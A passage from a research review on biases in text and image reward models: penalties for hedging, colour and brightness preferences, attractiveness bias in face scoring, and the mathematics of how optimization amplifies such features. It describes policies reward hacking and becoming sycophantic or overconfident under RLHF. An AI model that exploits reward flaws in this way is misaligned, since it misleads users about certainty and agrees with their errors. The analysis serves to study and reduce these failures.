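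The Stanford researchers found direct evidence that hedging is easy for reward models to detect. They trained a linear classifier, one of the simplest kinds, to tell hedged answers from unhedged ones using the reward models' internal activations. Given one answer of each kind, it picked out the hedged one between 81% and 100% of the time, depending on the reward model. After they removed a single direction from the activations, this fell to between 52% and 56%, close to guessing, which indicates that hedging lies along one direction and is about as available to the models as a feature can be.

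Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence ratings instead of phrases. They took answers from RewardBench and added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They then attached a random rating to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of an answer differed only in this rating, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher rating, even for answers that the benchmark marked as worse. The models also became much less accurate when the better answer had a low rating and the worse answer had a high one. The bias was weaker without the instruction, but went in the same direction.

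The Stanford group repeated this test with the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, because some reward models favoured particular numbers. They measured whether a model favoured higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. The correlation was zero for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.27 for three of the newer models, and 0.35 for Skywork Llama. Stated confidence and correctness are therefore linked in some recent models, but only weakly.

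Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same answer with different ratings, so that it learns to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output while the policy is training:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer with its confidence rating removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment rewards high confidence if the answer scores above average and penalizes it if the answer scores below.

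They judged the results by calibration error, the average gap between a policy's stated confidence and its accuracy. With Llama 3 8B on a set of common-sense questions, the error was 0.173 after ordinary training, 0.121 with the first remedy and 0.046 with the second, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. The gains were much smaller on GSM8K when the policy had to answer without showing its working. The policy was right only about 11% of the time, and its calibration error fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the first remedy and 0.80 with the second.

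Both remedies depend on imperfect indicators of correctness. The first assumes that chosen answers deserve confidence, but an answer can win a comparison and still be false. The second relies on the reward model's score, so if the model overrates a false answer, the adjustment gives the policy an extra reward for expressing confidence in it.

### A reward for confidence or a penalty for doubt

Many of these tests compare a confident answer with a doubtful one, so the result alone can't show whether the reward model rewards confidence or penalizes doubt. Leng and colleagues compared high confidence ratings with low ones, and their results would look the same if the models rewarded a 9, penalized a 2 or did both. Distinguishing these explanations requires a neutral version of the answer that expresses neither confidence nor doubt.

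Zhou and colleagues found that the DeBERTa model scored plain openings such as "It's" highest. Emphatic openings such as "I'm certain it's" scored 3.2 points lower, though they should have scored higher if the model rewarded confidence as such. Hedged openings scored another 2.7 points lower. This pattern fits a penalty for any comment on certainty, with a larger penalty for doubt. The training labels were similar, with annotators choosing plain texts most often and hedged texts least often.

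The Stanford test also used a plain statement as its baseline, so the 22.6 points measure a penalty for expressing doubt. It had no emphatic version, so it can't show whether the newer models would reward or penalize one. The only direct evidence on emphasis comes from a 2023 reward model that does poorly on current benchmarks.

The evidence on how human judges respond to confidence is less clear-cut. In the trivia game, emphasis raised people's reliance on an answer by only three percentage points, while a hedge lowered it by 77. But crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study judged answers written in an assertive style slightly more favorably than those in the default style. People may give some credit for an assertive style throughout an answer, even if they give none for an opening statement of certainty.

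Research on a generator suggests why doubt might be the more distinct feature. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested the language model Qwen3-4B on puzzles about objects hidden in boxes. Some puzzles had a definite answer and others called for a word such as "might". Suppressing 20 internal features associated with uncertainty cut the share of uncertain puzzles on which the model correctly expressed doubt from 99% to zero. Suppressing 20 features associated with certainty had no effect, and the model still gave definite answers wherever they were justified. Certainty seems to be this model's default, and doubt needs a specific signal to override it. Two of the Skywork reward models start from the same Qwen3 family and may represent doubt in a similar way, though nobody has tested this.

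Present evidence suggests that reward models favor a confident tone mainly by penalizing expressions of doubt. A policy trained on such a reward would be more likely to drop its hedges than to add phrases like "I'm absolutely certain", so a search for those phrases could miss the change. Lowering the score of emphatic phrases would not correct the bias, because a wrong answer can omit hedges without using emphatic phrases. Since hedges add words, a penalty on length can also make a policy sound more confident.

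## Colour, brightness and attractive faces in image reward models

A program can change the colour and brightness of a picture with simple arithmetic, so these features are easier to isolate than length or tone. The attractiveness of a face is much harder to isolate, but researchers have studied it at more stages, from human judgments to reward models to the faces that generators produce.

### Measuring brightness and colour

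A digital picture stores a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, each from 0 to 255. A pixel's brightness $Y$ is a weighted sum of the three, because the eye is most sensitive to green. Its saturation $S$ measures how far it is from grey:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, \qquad S = \frac{\max(R,G,B) - \min(R,G,B)}{\max(R,G,B)}$$

Averaging $Y$ and $S$ over all pixels gives the picture's mean brightness and mean saturation. The standard deviation of $Y$ is a common measure of contrast.

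The colourfulness score of David Hasler and Sabine Süsstrunk, from 2003, also depends on how much the colours vary across the picture. It uses a red–green difference, $rg = R - G$, and a yellow–blue difference, $yb = \tfrac{1}{2}(R+G) - B$. With $\mu$ for the mean and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation over all pixels, the score is

$$C = \sqrt{\sigma_{rg}^2 + \sigma_{yb}^2} + 0.3\sqrt{\mu_{rg}^2 + \mu_{yb}^2}$$

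A pure red picture has the maximum saturation of 1 and a colourfulness of 86. If half of it is cyan instead, saturation stays at 1 but colourfulness rises to 285. Neither number measures quality. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses colourfulness as one component of artificial users' tastes and notes that not every user will prefer more colourful pictures.

In a recolouring test, multiplying every pixel value by 1.2 would, by these formulas, raise brightness, contrast and colourfulness by 20% each, so any of the three could explain a higher score. Replacing $R$ with $Y + k(R - Y)$, and doing the same for $G$ and $B$, multiplies colourfulness by $k$ and leaves brightness and contrast unchanged, as long as no value leaves the range from 0 to 255. A direct test would score several versions of each picture made this way and compare the score differences with the log-odds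 of people's choices between the versions.

### Opposite leanings in HPSv2 and PickScore

Two studies of inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of a picture, compared reward models by what generators learn from them. In *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), Shen, Yuan and colleagues used two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, which differ in architecture and training method. Each generator produced 16 versions for each masked picture and prompt. The researchers then trained the generator with DPO, using the version a reward model scored highest as the chosen output and the one it scored lowest as the rejected output.

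They repeated this with nine scorers. Judging from example pictures, they concluded that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, vivid colours and complex, detailed compositions, while PickScore favours dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions.

The same five researchers later quantified these impressions. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 to rate the trained generators' pictures for brightness, composition and colour. Higher ratings meant brighter, more complex and more vivid pictures.

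| Generator | Reward model used in training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The gap in colour is almost 11 points for BrushNet but about 1 point for FLUX.1 Fill. A second rater, the open model Qwen3-VL, ranked the pictures in the same order with smaller gaps. Its colour gaps were 3 points for BrushNet and 0.3 points for FLUX.1 Fill.

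The ratings show that training on HPSv2 produces brighter and more vivid pictures than training on PickScore. They don't show that PickScore favours dim and muted pictures, as the researchers concluded, because the comparison leaves out ratings of the generators before training. PickScore's scores might not depend on colour, or might even be slightly higher for colourful pictures. The learning rate may also have contributed to the difference. In the tuned settings for BrushNet, it was 100 times as high with HPSv2 as with PickScore, so if the ratings come from those runs, HPSv2 may have changed the generator more.

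Whether a reward model's bias towards vivid pictures does harm depends on the generator. BrushNet's pictures were already vibrant. Training it with HPSv2 raised GPT-4's rating of their overall quality only from 79.4 to 79.9, while training with PickScore under identical settings raised it to 82.7. FLUX.1 Fill produces plainer pictures, and HPSv2 helped it slightly more than PickScore did, with ratings of 84.7 and 84.2. Human ratings of colour rise to a peak and then fall as colour increases, so rewarding more colour can improve a dull picture but spoil one that is already vivid.

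### Why two models of human choice disagree

HPSv2 and PickScore are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. If people always favoured the most eye-catching picture and reward models inherited that bias, both models should score bright and vivid pictures higher. To look for the cause in the training data, Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate 1,000 preference pairs from each dataset on the same three features.

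In HPSv2's data, the chosen pictures outscored the rejected ones by 1.4 points in brightness, 3.6 in composition and 4.1 in colour. In Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. Yuan and colleagues regard this as a natural explanation of the two models' opposite preferences, but it explains only HPSv2's preference for vivid pictures. Pick-a-Pic's labels show almost no preference either way, which would explain PickScore having no colour preference, but not its preference for muted colour.

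The preference for vivid pictures in HPSv2's data may also reflect image quality. The pictures come from generators of very different quality, and if the better ones also use stronger colours, annotators could be choosing vivid pictures for reasons other than colour.

The two groups of judges also had different tasks. Pick-a-Pic's users judged pictures made from their own prompts, while HPSv2's annotators ranked pictures made from other people's prompts. A user who asked for a foggy street at night has a good reason to choose the darker picture, but an annotator with no stake in the prompt may choose the more striking one.

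An average near zero can also result from strong tastes that cancel out. Bai and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users. Among users with 31 to 60 training pairs, the individual weights predicted 77.1% of new choices, compared with 69.3% for a single shared set. Bai and colleagues don't report how these users differ on brightness or colour, but the gain shows that their tastes differ in ways that one score can't represent.

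Researchers have also reported colour casts, or tints over a whole picture. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), by Shen, Li and colleagues, links HPSv2 to reddish tones, PickScore to purple pictures and ImageReward to overexposed areas. It presents these as known weaknesses that a generator can exploit, not as experimental results. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues associate training on human preferences with artefacts that include oversaturation and excessive brightness.

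If these reports are right, "favours vivid colour" is too simple a description. A purple cast can occur in a muted picture, and we would not expect human judges to find purple more noticeable than red. A test for colour casts should record the averages of $rg$ and $yb$ separately, because the colourfulness score combines them and loses the direction of the tint.

### Requests for unconventional pictures

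A preference for clean, bright pictures does the most harm when the user has asked for something else. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this with prompts for deliberately unattractive or unconventional images, which an artist might want for satire or to convey distress. They chose two to four visual qualities, such as lighting, colour or detail, for each of 300 ordinary captions. A language model then rewrote each caption to ask for the version of those qualities that annotation guidelines describe as bad.

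Image generators produced one picture from the original caption and another from the rewritten one. Each scorer scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model labelled which picture fitted that prompt better, and its labels agreed closely with those of human raters. In one example, the prompt asked for poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality look. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture with these qualities and 11.56 to the clean one.

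| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Chose the picture that fitted the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

ImageReward starts from BLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2.1 start from CLIP. All three did worse than the networks they came from, so the original networks could recognize the requested effects, and preference training made the scores less responsive to them. One limitation of the test is that the unconventional picture was almost always the right choice, so a scorer that gave odd pictures higher scores regardless of the prompt would also have done well. But there is no reason to think that BLIP or CLIP does this.

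In a more controlled test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people and used an image editor to make the same people look angry, fearful or sad. When the prompt asked for the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time, the fearful face 32% of the time and the sad face 44% of the time. BLIP scored the requested emotion higher 96%, 79% and 95% of the time, respectively. The edited pictures are close to counterfactual pairs, so they show that a smile can outweigh an explicit instruction in HPSv3's scores.

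Real photographs gave a similar result. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure and similar effects, mostly from a dataset of pictures on photography websites. For each one, they generated a picture of the same content without the effect. With a prompt that requested the effect, HPSv3 scored the generated picture an average of 5.9 points higher than the photograph, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for the look of degraded film and about 8 for extreme exposure. The two pictures in each pair differ in many other ways, so these gaps don't measure the effect of blur or exposure alone.

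HPSv3 is the newest of these reward models and has the most training data, yet it did worst. One possible reason is how its developers selected their labels. Guo and colleagues point out that the developers admitted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80% of the time, and kept only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes careless labels, but also pairs on which tastes differ. If 60% of people prefer the cleaner of two pictures, the difference in score should equal the log-odds of that preference, about 0.4. A model that learns only from nearly unanimous pairs, where the log-odds are about 3, may give cleanliness a much larger bonus and apply it to contested pairs too.

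Guo and colleagues don't regard any of this as a technical failure, since the models were built to find pictures that most people like. They argue that a single average taste should not override what a user asked for. Pleasing the majority is a reasonable default when a prompt doesn't mention blur or noise, since these are usually defects. But HPSv3 scores a picture together with its prompt, and a careful judge would not mark a picture down for blur that the prompt asked for.

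### Attractive faces and human rankings

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, first studied human judges, recruiting 51 people online and keeping the results of 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. Some were instructed to rank them by image fidelity or quality, and the others by their own aesthetic preference. The participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

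The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. The analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. For each participant, the researchers calculated how much more attractive that person found the higher-ranked photograph than the lower-ranked one, averaged over the 20 sets.

Participants tended to rank the more attractive face higher whether they were told to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Only the fidelity result is clear evidence of a bias, because people may reasonably find a picture of an attractive face more pleasing, but the attractiveness is no reason to think the picture has higher fidelity.

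Participants rated attractiveness after they had ranked the faces, so they may have adjusted their ratings to match their earlier choices. The photographs could also differ in lighting, focus or pose, and a flattering photograph may be a better picture as well as making the face look more attractive. None had a "blurry" label in the dataset, but that rules out only the most obvious difference.

The evidence that the wording of the instruction mattered is weaker. Attractiveness was more closely tied to rank under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028), but this was a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. People who took longer over the survey showed less bias, but this relationship was not statistically significant.

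The researchers tested how the bias could affect a public ranking of image generators by using participants' choices to simulate matches between real and generated faces. From each set, they picked the less attractive real photograph and the more attractive generated face. They scored the matches with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the winner of each match takes points from the loser. Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished with an average rating of 1,562 and the real ones with 1,438.

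A lead of 124 points means the generated face should win about 67% of matches. With the selection reversed, the more attractive real photographs led the less attractive generated faces by only 12 points, which means winning about 52% of matches. The difference in attractiveness was much smaller in this version, at 10 points instead of 34.

A straight line through these two results suggests that real photographs would trail by about 19 points if the faces were equally attractive, though two results are too few to establish a trend. If participants saw little difference in realism between real and generated faces, realism would have done little to offset the effect of attractiveness. A generator with visible flaws might not gain as much from attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues describe the simulation as a constructed example of a possible weakness, not a measurement of any existing leaderboard.

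In the simulation, the generated faces led by 131 points when participants ranked by aesthetic preference and by 117 when they ranked by fidelity. The instruction to rank by fidelity therefore removed only about a tenth of the lead.

### Editing forty features of a face

Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models have the same bias. They took 100 faces from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, from blond hair to "attractive". They used an image-editing network to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, with four random strengths per attribute, which produced 16,000 pictures. For scorers that need a prompt, they used "a photo of a face". The table shows the attribute whose strength correlated most closely with each scorer's output.

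| Scorer | Trained on preference pairs | Strongest attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Yes | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Yes | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Yes | Narrow eyes | −0.39 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | No | Blond hair | 0.37 |
| CLIP | No | Heavy makeup | −0.33 |

Attractiveness ranked first for four of the five preference-trained models and fourth, at 0.30, for ImageReward. It was not among the top five attributes for either control. Several of the preference-trained models start from CLIP, so the contrast with CLIP suggests that these models acquired the bias from preference data.

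When the prompt was a detailed description of the picture written by a language model, the correlation with attractiveness disappeared for ImageReward and shrank for most of the other scorers. Perhaps a detailed prompt makes the score depend on more than the general look of the face.

The edits meant to make faces more attractive may have changed other features too. The network learned "attractive" from one group of annotators' labels, and strengthening it could also make a face younger, slimmer or more heavily made up, or smooth its skin. Youth, an oval face and arched eyebrows also raised PickScore's output, which fits this concern. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the edits can't show that attractiveness alone raised the scores.

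They therefore also tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which its training data had included. Its scores correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness, both in CelebA-HQ and in a second collection with beauty ratings from 1 to 5. They then used lasso regression, which drops predictors one by one as a penalty on their weights increases. "Attractive" was the last of the 40 attributes to drop out, at a penalty of 0.63, and the next strongest, wearing a hat, dropped out at 0.25. The editing network can't explain these results because the photographs were unedited, but they could still arise because attractive celebrities appear in better photographs.

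One example shows how the bias could distort an evaluation. Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, produced an attractive face with misshapen irises and odd teeth. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, from 2026, turned a blurred copy of it into an unattractive face with no obvious flaws. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and MPS all scored the Stable Diffusion face higher.

### What generators learn about faces

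Mannering and colleagues trained a network on people's ratings of real faces so that they could measure attractiveness in large numbers of pictures. It agreed with the "attractive" labels on 81% of test photographs. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator on PickScore. Predicted attractiveness rose for both models over three passes through the training data, and the faces became younger and more often female.

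In a further experiment, the researchers optimized images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" to score higher on HPSv2.1. They used ReNO, which adjusts the random noise the generator starts from and leaves the generator itself unchanged. Optimization raised the faces' predicted attractiveness, contrary to the prompt. For PixArt-α, which followed the prompt well at first, the average rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. For SDXL-Turbo, which followed the prompt less well at first, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

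HPSv2.1 is supposed to reward pictures for matching the prompt, but optimizing for a higher score made the pictures match less well. The researchers changed only the optimization and kept the prompt and generator fixed, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. It doesn't show that HPSv2.1 responds to attractiveness itself, because smooth skin, even lighting or youth could raise both the score and the predicted attractiveness.

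In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same noise optimization to study exposed skin. They started from everyday prompts that didn't call for bare skin or sexual content, such as a person holding a cellphone, and measured exposed skin as a share of the visible person. Optimizing for PickScore increased this share more than optimizing for any other scorer they tested, and the increase was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. The share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

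They also found that optimization changed people's apparent race. With prompts that named only an occupation, a classifier labelled the final person White in 89% of pictures that had started with a non-White person when HPS was the reward, and in 76% when ImageReward was. A preference for bright pictures may not fully explain this, although HPSv2 favours brightness and ImageReward reportedly favours overexposure. When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched sets of faces, both models ranked Asian faces lowest on average, which a simple preference for lighter skin would not predict.

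ImageReward was the least sensitive to attractiveness of the five preference-trained models in the editing experiment, but it was among the worst at preserving apparent race. A low score on one kind of facial bias therefore does not reliably predict a low score on another.

### Reducing the effect of attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. For prompts that don't, they adjust the score $S$ of a finished reward model using the predicted attractiveness $A$ of the face:

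$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert S - \hat S \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

The first term of the loss keeps the new score $\hat S$ close to the old one. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are independent. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The method fits only $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ and doesn't retrain the reward model, so it takes little compute.

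The researchers generated 10,000 faces with each of five generators, fitted the adjustment on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 9,000. Across four reward models, the correlation between score and predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the adjustment and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

The original correlations are much lower than those in the editing experiment. A correlation of 0.35 means that attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores, and in most cases the share was smaller. With detailed prompts and ordinary outputs, attractiveness has a modest influence on which picture scores higher. It can still have a large effect on a generator whose training steadily favours it.

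The fall in correlation is also less impressive than it looks. Subtracting the right multiple of $A$ can always bring the correlation with $A$ to zero on the pictures used for fitting, so some fall on similar pictures was almost certain. A harder test would be to check whether the adjusted scores agree better with careful judgements of image quality. If attractive faces do appear in better pictures, the adjustment removes some of the credit those pictures deserve. The adjustment also depends on the attractiveness network, which has learned the tastes of the people who rated its training photographs.

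Changing how annotators work would address the bias earlier. ImageReward's annotators rated each picture for prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking it, and Mannering and colleagues suggest that this may have focused their attention on quality and slowed them down. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers' ratings followed an answer's errors more closely when they had first gone through a list of possible errors. But ImageReward also differs from the other models in its starting network and training pictures, which could instead explain its weaker bias.

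### Salience or a halo effect

Mannering and colleagues attribute the human bias to the halo effect, a tendency to assume that attractive people have other good qualities, such as kindness or intelligence. In this case, the good impression of the person would extend to the picture. Participants also ranked faces higher when they found them trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker, and familiarity had no significant effect. This pattern is consistent with a halo effect, since people tend to assume that attractive people are trustworthy.

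Salience is a different explanation. In the theory of Bordalo and colleagues, people overweight whichever attribute differs most among the options. If four portraits look about equally realistic but some of the faces are much more attractive than others, attractiveness stands out and may influence the ranking even when the question is about fidelity. But salience alone can't explain why the bias favours attractive faces. A scarred or very unusual face also draws attention, and it would rank highly if attention were enough.

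Both processes could be at work, with salience determining how much weight people give to attractiveness and the halo effect turning it into a judgement about quality. Slower participants tended to show less bias, which could mean that the salience effect fades with time or that these participants took the instructions more seriously.

An experiment could distinguish the salience and halo accounts by adding visible flaws to some of the pictures. On the salience account, attractiveness should lose much of its influence once realism varies more than attractiveness does. On the halo account, people should also overlook flaws in attractive faces that they would notice in others. Showing annotators faces of similar attractiveness would reduce a salience effect, while reducing a halo effect might require asking them to mark specific flaws before giving an overall verdict.

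## How optimizing against the reward amplifies a conspicuous feature

In Mannering and colleagues' experiments, attractiveness explained little of the variation in reward scores for ordinary generated faces, yet optimizing against HPSv2.1 made faces much more attractive, even when the prompt asked for the opposite. A weak association can have a large effect because optimization keeps pushing outputs in the same direction. How much a feature changes depends on how closely it correlates with the score, how much it varies between outputs, and how hard the developer optimizes.

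### Selecting the best of N outputs

Suppose a policy answers one prompt many times, and the lengths and scores of its answers are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. If $g$ is length and $r$ is score, both in standard deviations from their averages, then

$$g = \rho\, r + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random variation in length that has nothing to do with the score. Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest $r$ regardless of $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ still averages zero among the selected answers. Let $e_N$ be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The selected answers then average $e_N$ in score and $\rho\, e_N$ in length.

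| N | Expected maximum | Shift at ρ = 0.10 | Shift at ρ = 0.30 | Shift at ρ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 1.02 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 2.33 |

The 2023 reward model trained on WebGPT has the highest correlation in the table, 0.72. The lowest, 0.10, is the average size of the correlation for the five reward models in the Stanford study when they scored answers to the same open-ended prompt. Selecting answers with the WebGPT model would therefore lengthen them about seven times as much.

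The expected maximum grows slowly. Going from 8 answers to 64 takes eight times as much computation and adds only 0.7 standard deviations to the shift at the highest correlation. Best-of-N can also return only answers that the policy would have written without it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that doesn't need the normal distribution:

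$$\mathbb{E}_{N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $U$ is the share of the policy's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher than the given output. The formula depends only on the outputs' ranking, not on the gaps between their scores.

The formula also shows that when N is large, selection depends on the very top of the ranking. With N = 8, best-of-N is 3.8 times as likely as a single draw to return an output near the 90th percentile. With N = 64, it is 0.08 times as likely to return one near the 90th percentile, but 34 times as likely to return one near the 99th. A feature that is common among high-scoring outputs but rare among the very best could become more frequent at first and then less frequent as N grows.

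### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further than selection can. For a single prompt, the training objective with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

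where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the original one with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that if two outputs were equally likely before training, their probabilities at the optimum differ by a factor of $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$. The WebGPT labels imply a bonus of 0.23 for length. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would produce the longer of two otherwise equal answers 1.26 times as often as the shorter one, which matches the annotators' odds. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value Singhal and colleagues used, it would produce the longer answer about 300 times as often. Training usually stops well before this optimum, but moves towards it.

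To see how a feature changes along the way, let $t = 1/\beta$ stand for the optimization pressure. A small increase in $t$ raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average and lowers that of the rest, in proportion to their distance from the average. The mean of any feature $g$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r)$$

where the covariance is over the outputs of the optimal policy at pressure $t$. If feature and score are jointly normal, the covariance stays constant, and the feature shifts by $\rho\,\sigma_r/\beta$ of its standard deviations, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Unlike the shift from best-of-N, this grows in direct proportion to the pressure.

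A feature that is either present or absent behaves differently. If it adds a fixed bonus $b$ and is unrelated to everything else in the score, training multiplies its odds by $e^{b/\beta}$. Suppose a policy uses bold type in 0.4% of its answers and each increase in optimization pressure multiplies the odds by ten. The share rises to 3.9% after the first increase, 29% after the second and 80% after the third. A developer who checks the outputs after the first increase might reasonably see no problem.

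Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's scores predict if optimizing against it will make replies more or less sycophantic. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-N to replies from a different model. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

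The test confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. Shapira and colleagues also show that strong optimization could reverse the direction, because rare outputs with extremely high scores can outweigh a difference in averages.

### Why cheap features move first

Optimization favors changes that raise the score a lot for a small departure from the original policy. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of independent features, and feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ and variance $s_j^2$ among the policy's outputs. Its covariance with the score is $w_j s_j^2$, so at low optimization pressure its mean shifts by $w_j s_j^2/\beta$. If length and accuracy have equal weights but length has twice the standard deviation, the mean of length shifts four times as far and length contributes four times as much to the gain in score.

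Policies readily produce answers of many lengths and pictures of many brightness levels, but their accuracy on a hard question may hardly vary. If a policy gets the answer right only once in a thousand tries, training has few correct answers to reinforce, however much the reward model values them. The variance in accuracy is then about 0.001, compared with 0.25 when the policy is right half the time. Length and brightness are probably also easier for training to change because one general change to the policy can affect its outputs for every prompt, whereas learning a fact helps with only a few.

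*Are we really tilting?* (2026) gives examples from image guidance, which steers a picture towards a higher reward while the generator is producing it. In one case, the reward was the brightness inside a circle at the top right of the picture minus the brightness outside it. Ordinary guidance raised this reward by removing the welder specified in the prompt, but a gentler form reached a high reward without removing him. In another case, the reward was ImageReward and the prompt described a colourful outdoor market. Guidance brightened the lamps and left the rest of the picture washed out. These are individual pictures, so they don't show how common the problem is.

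Some training algorithms also enlarge small differences in score. GRPO, which developers now often use for images, generates a group of outputs for one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Two pictures that score 10.00 and 10.02 therefore have the same influence on training as two that score 8 and 12. If the first two differ mainly in saturation, that slight preference affects training as strongly as a real difference in quality would.

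He and colleagues found that reward models often give similar pictures nearly equal scores, and that not dividing by the standard deviation reduced reward hacking. They trained a generator, without a KL penalty, to write legible text in pictures. Its average HPSv3 score, which the training did not use, fell from 9.70 to 8.11 with the division and to 8.32 without it, so the division accounted for only a small part of the drop.

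### Scores beyond the range of the training data

A reward model is trained on a limited range of outputs, and optimization can push a feature well outside that range. The score may then be unreliable, which the formulas so far do not account for.

In the colour experiments, people's ratings rose as colour grew stronger, peaked, and then fell. Suppose that strengthening colour by $z$ standard deviations changes a picture's value to careful judges by $0.4z - 0.2z^2$, which peaks at $z = 1$. If nearly all the training pictures lie close to $z = 0$, where the curve is almost straight, a reward model could learn the bonus $0.4z$ and apply it to much stronger colour too.

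| Average shift in colour | Bonus from the reward model | Value to careful judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.7 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 3.0 | 1.20 | −0.60 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a bonus that is about right for ordinary pictures can become badly wrong after optimization. With a correlation of 0.72, best-of-8 would stop near the peak and best-of-64 would lose half the benefit. Training could go much further and make the pictures worse than they were at the start. An audit set of ordinary pictures would not reveal the error, because the reward model and the judges nearly agree on those.

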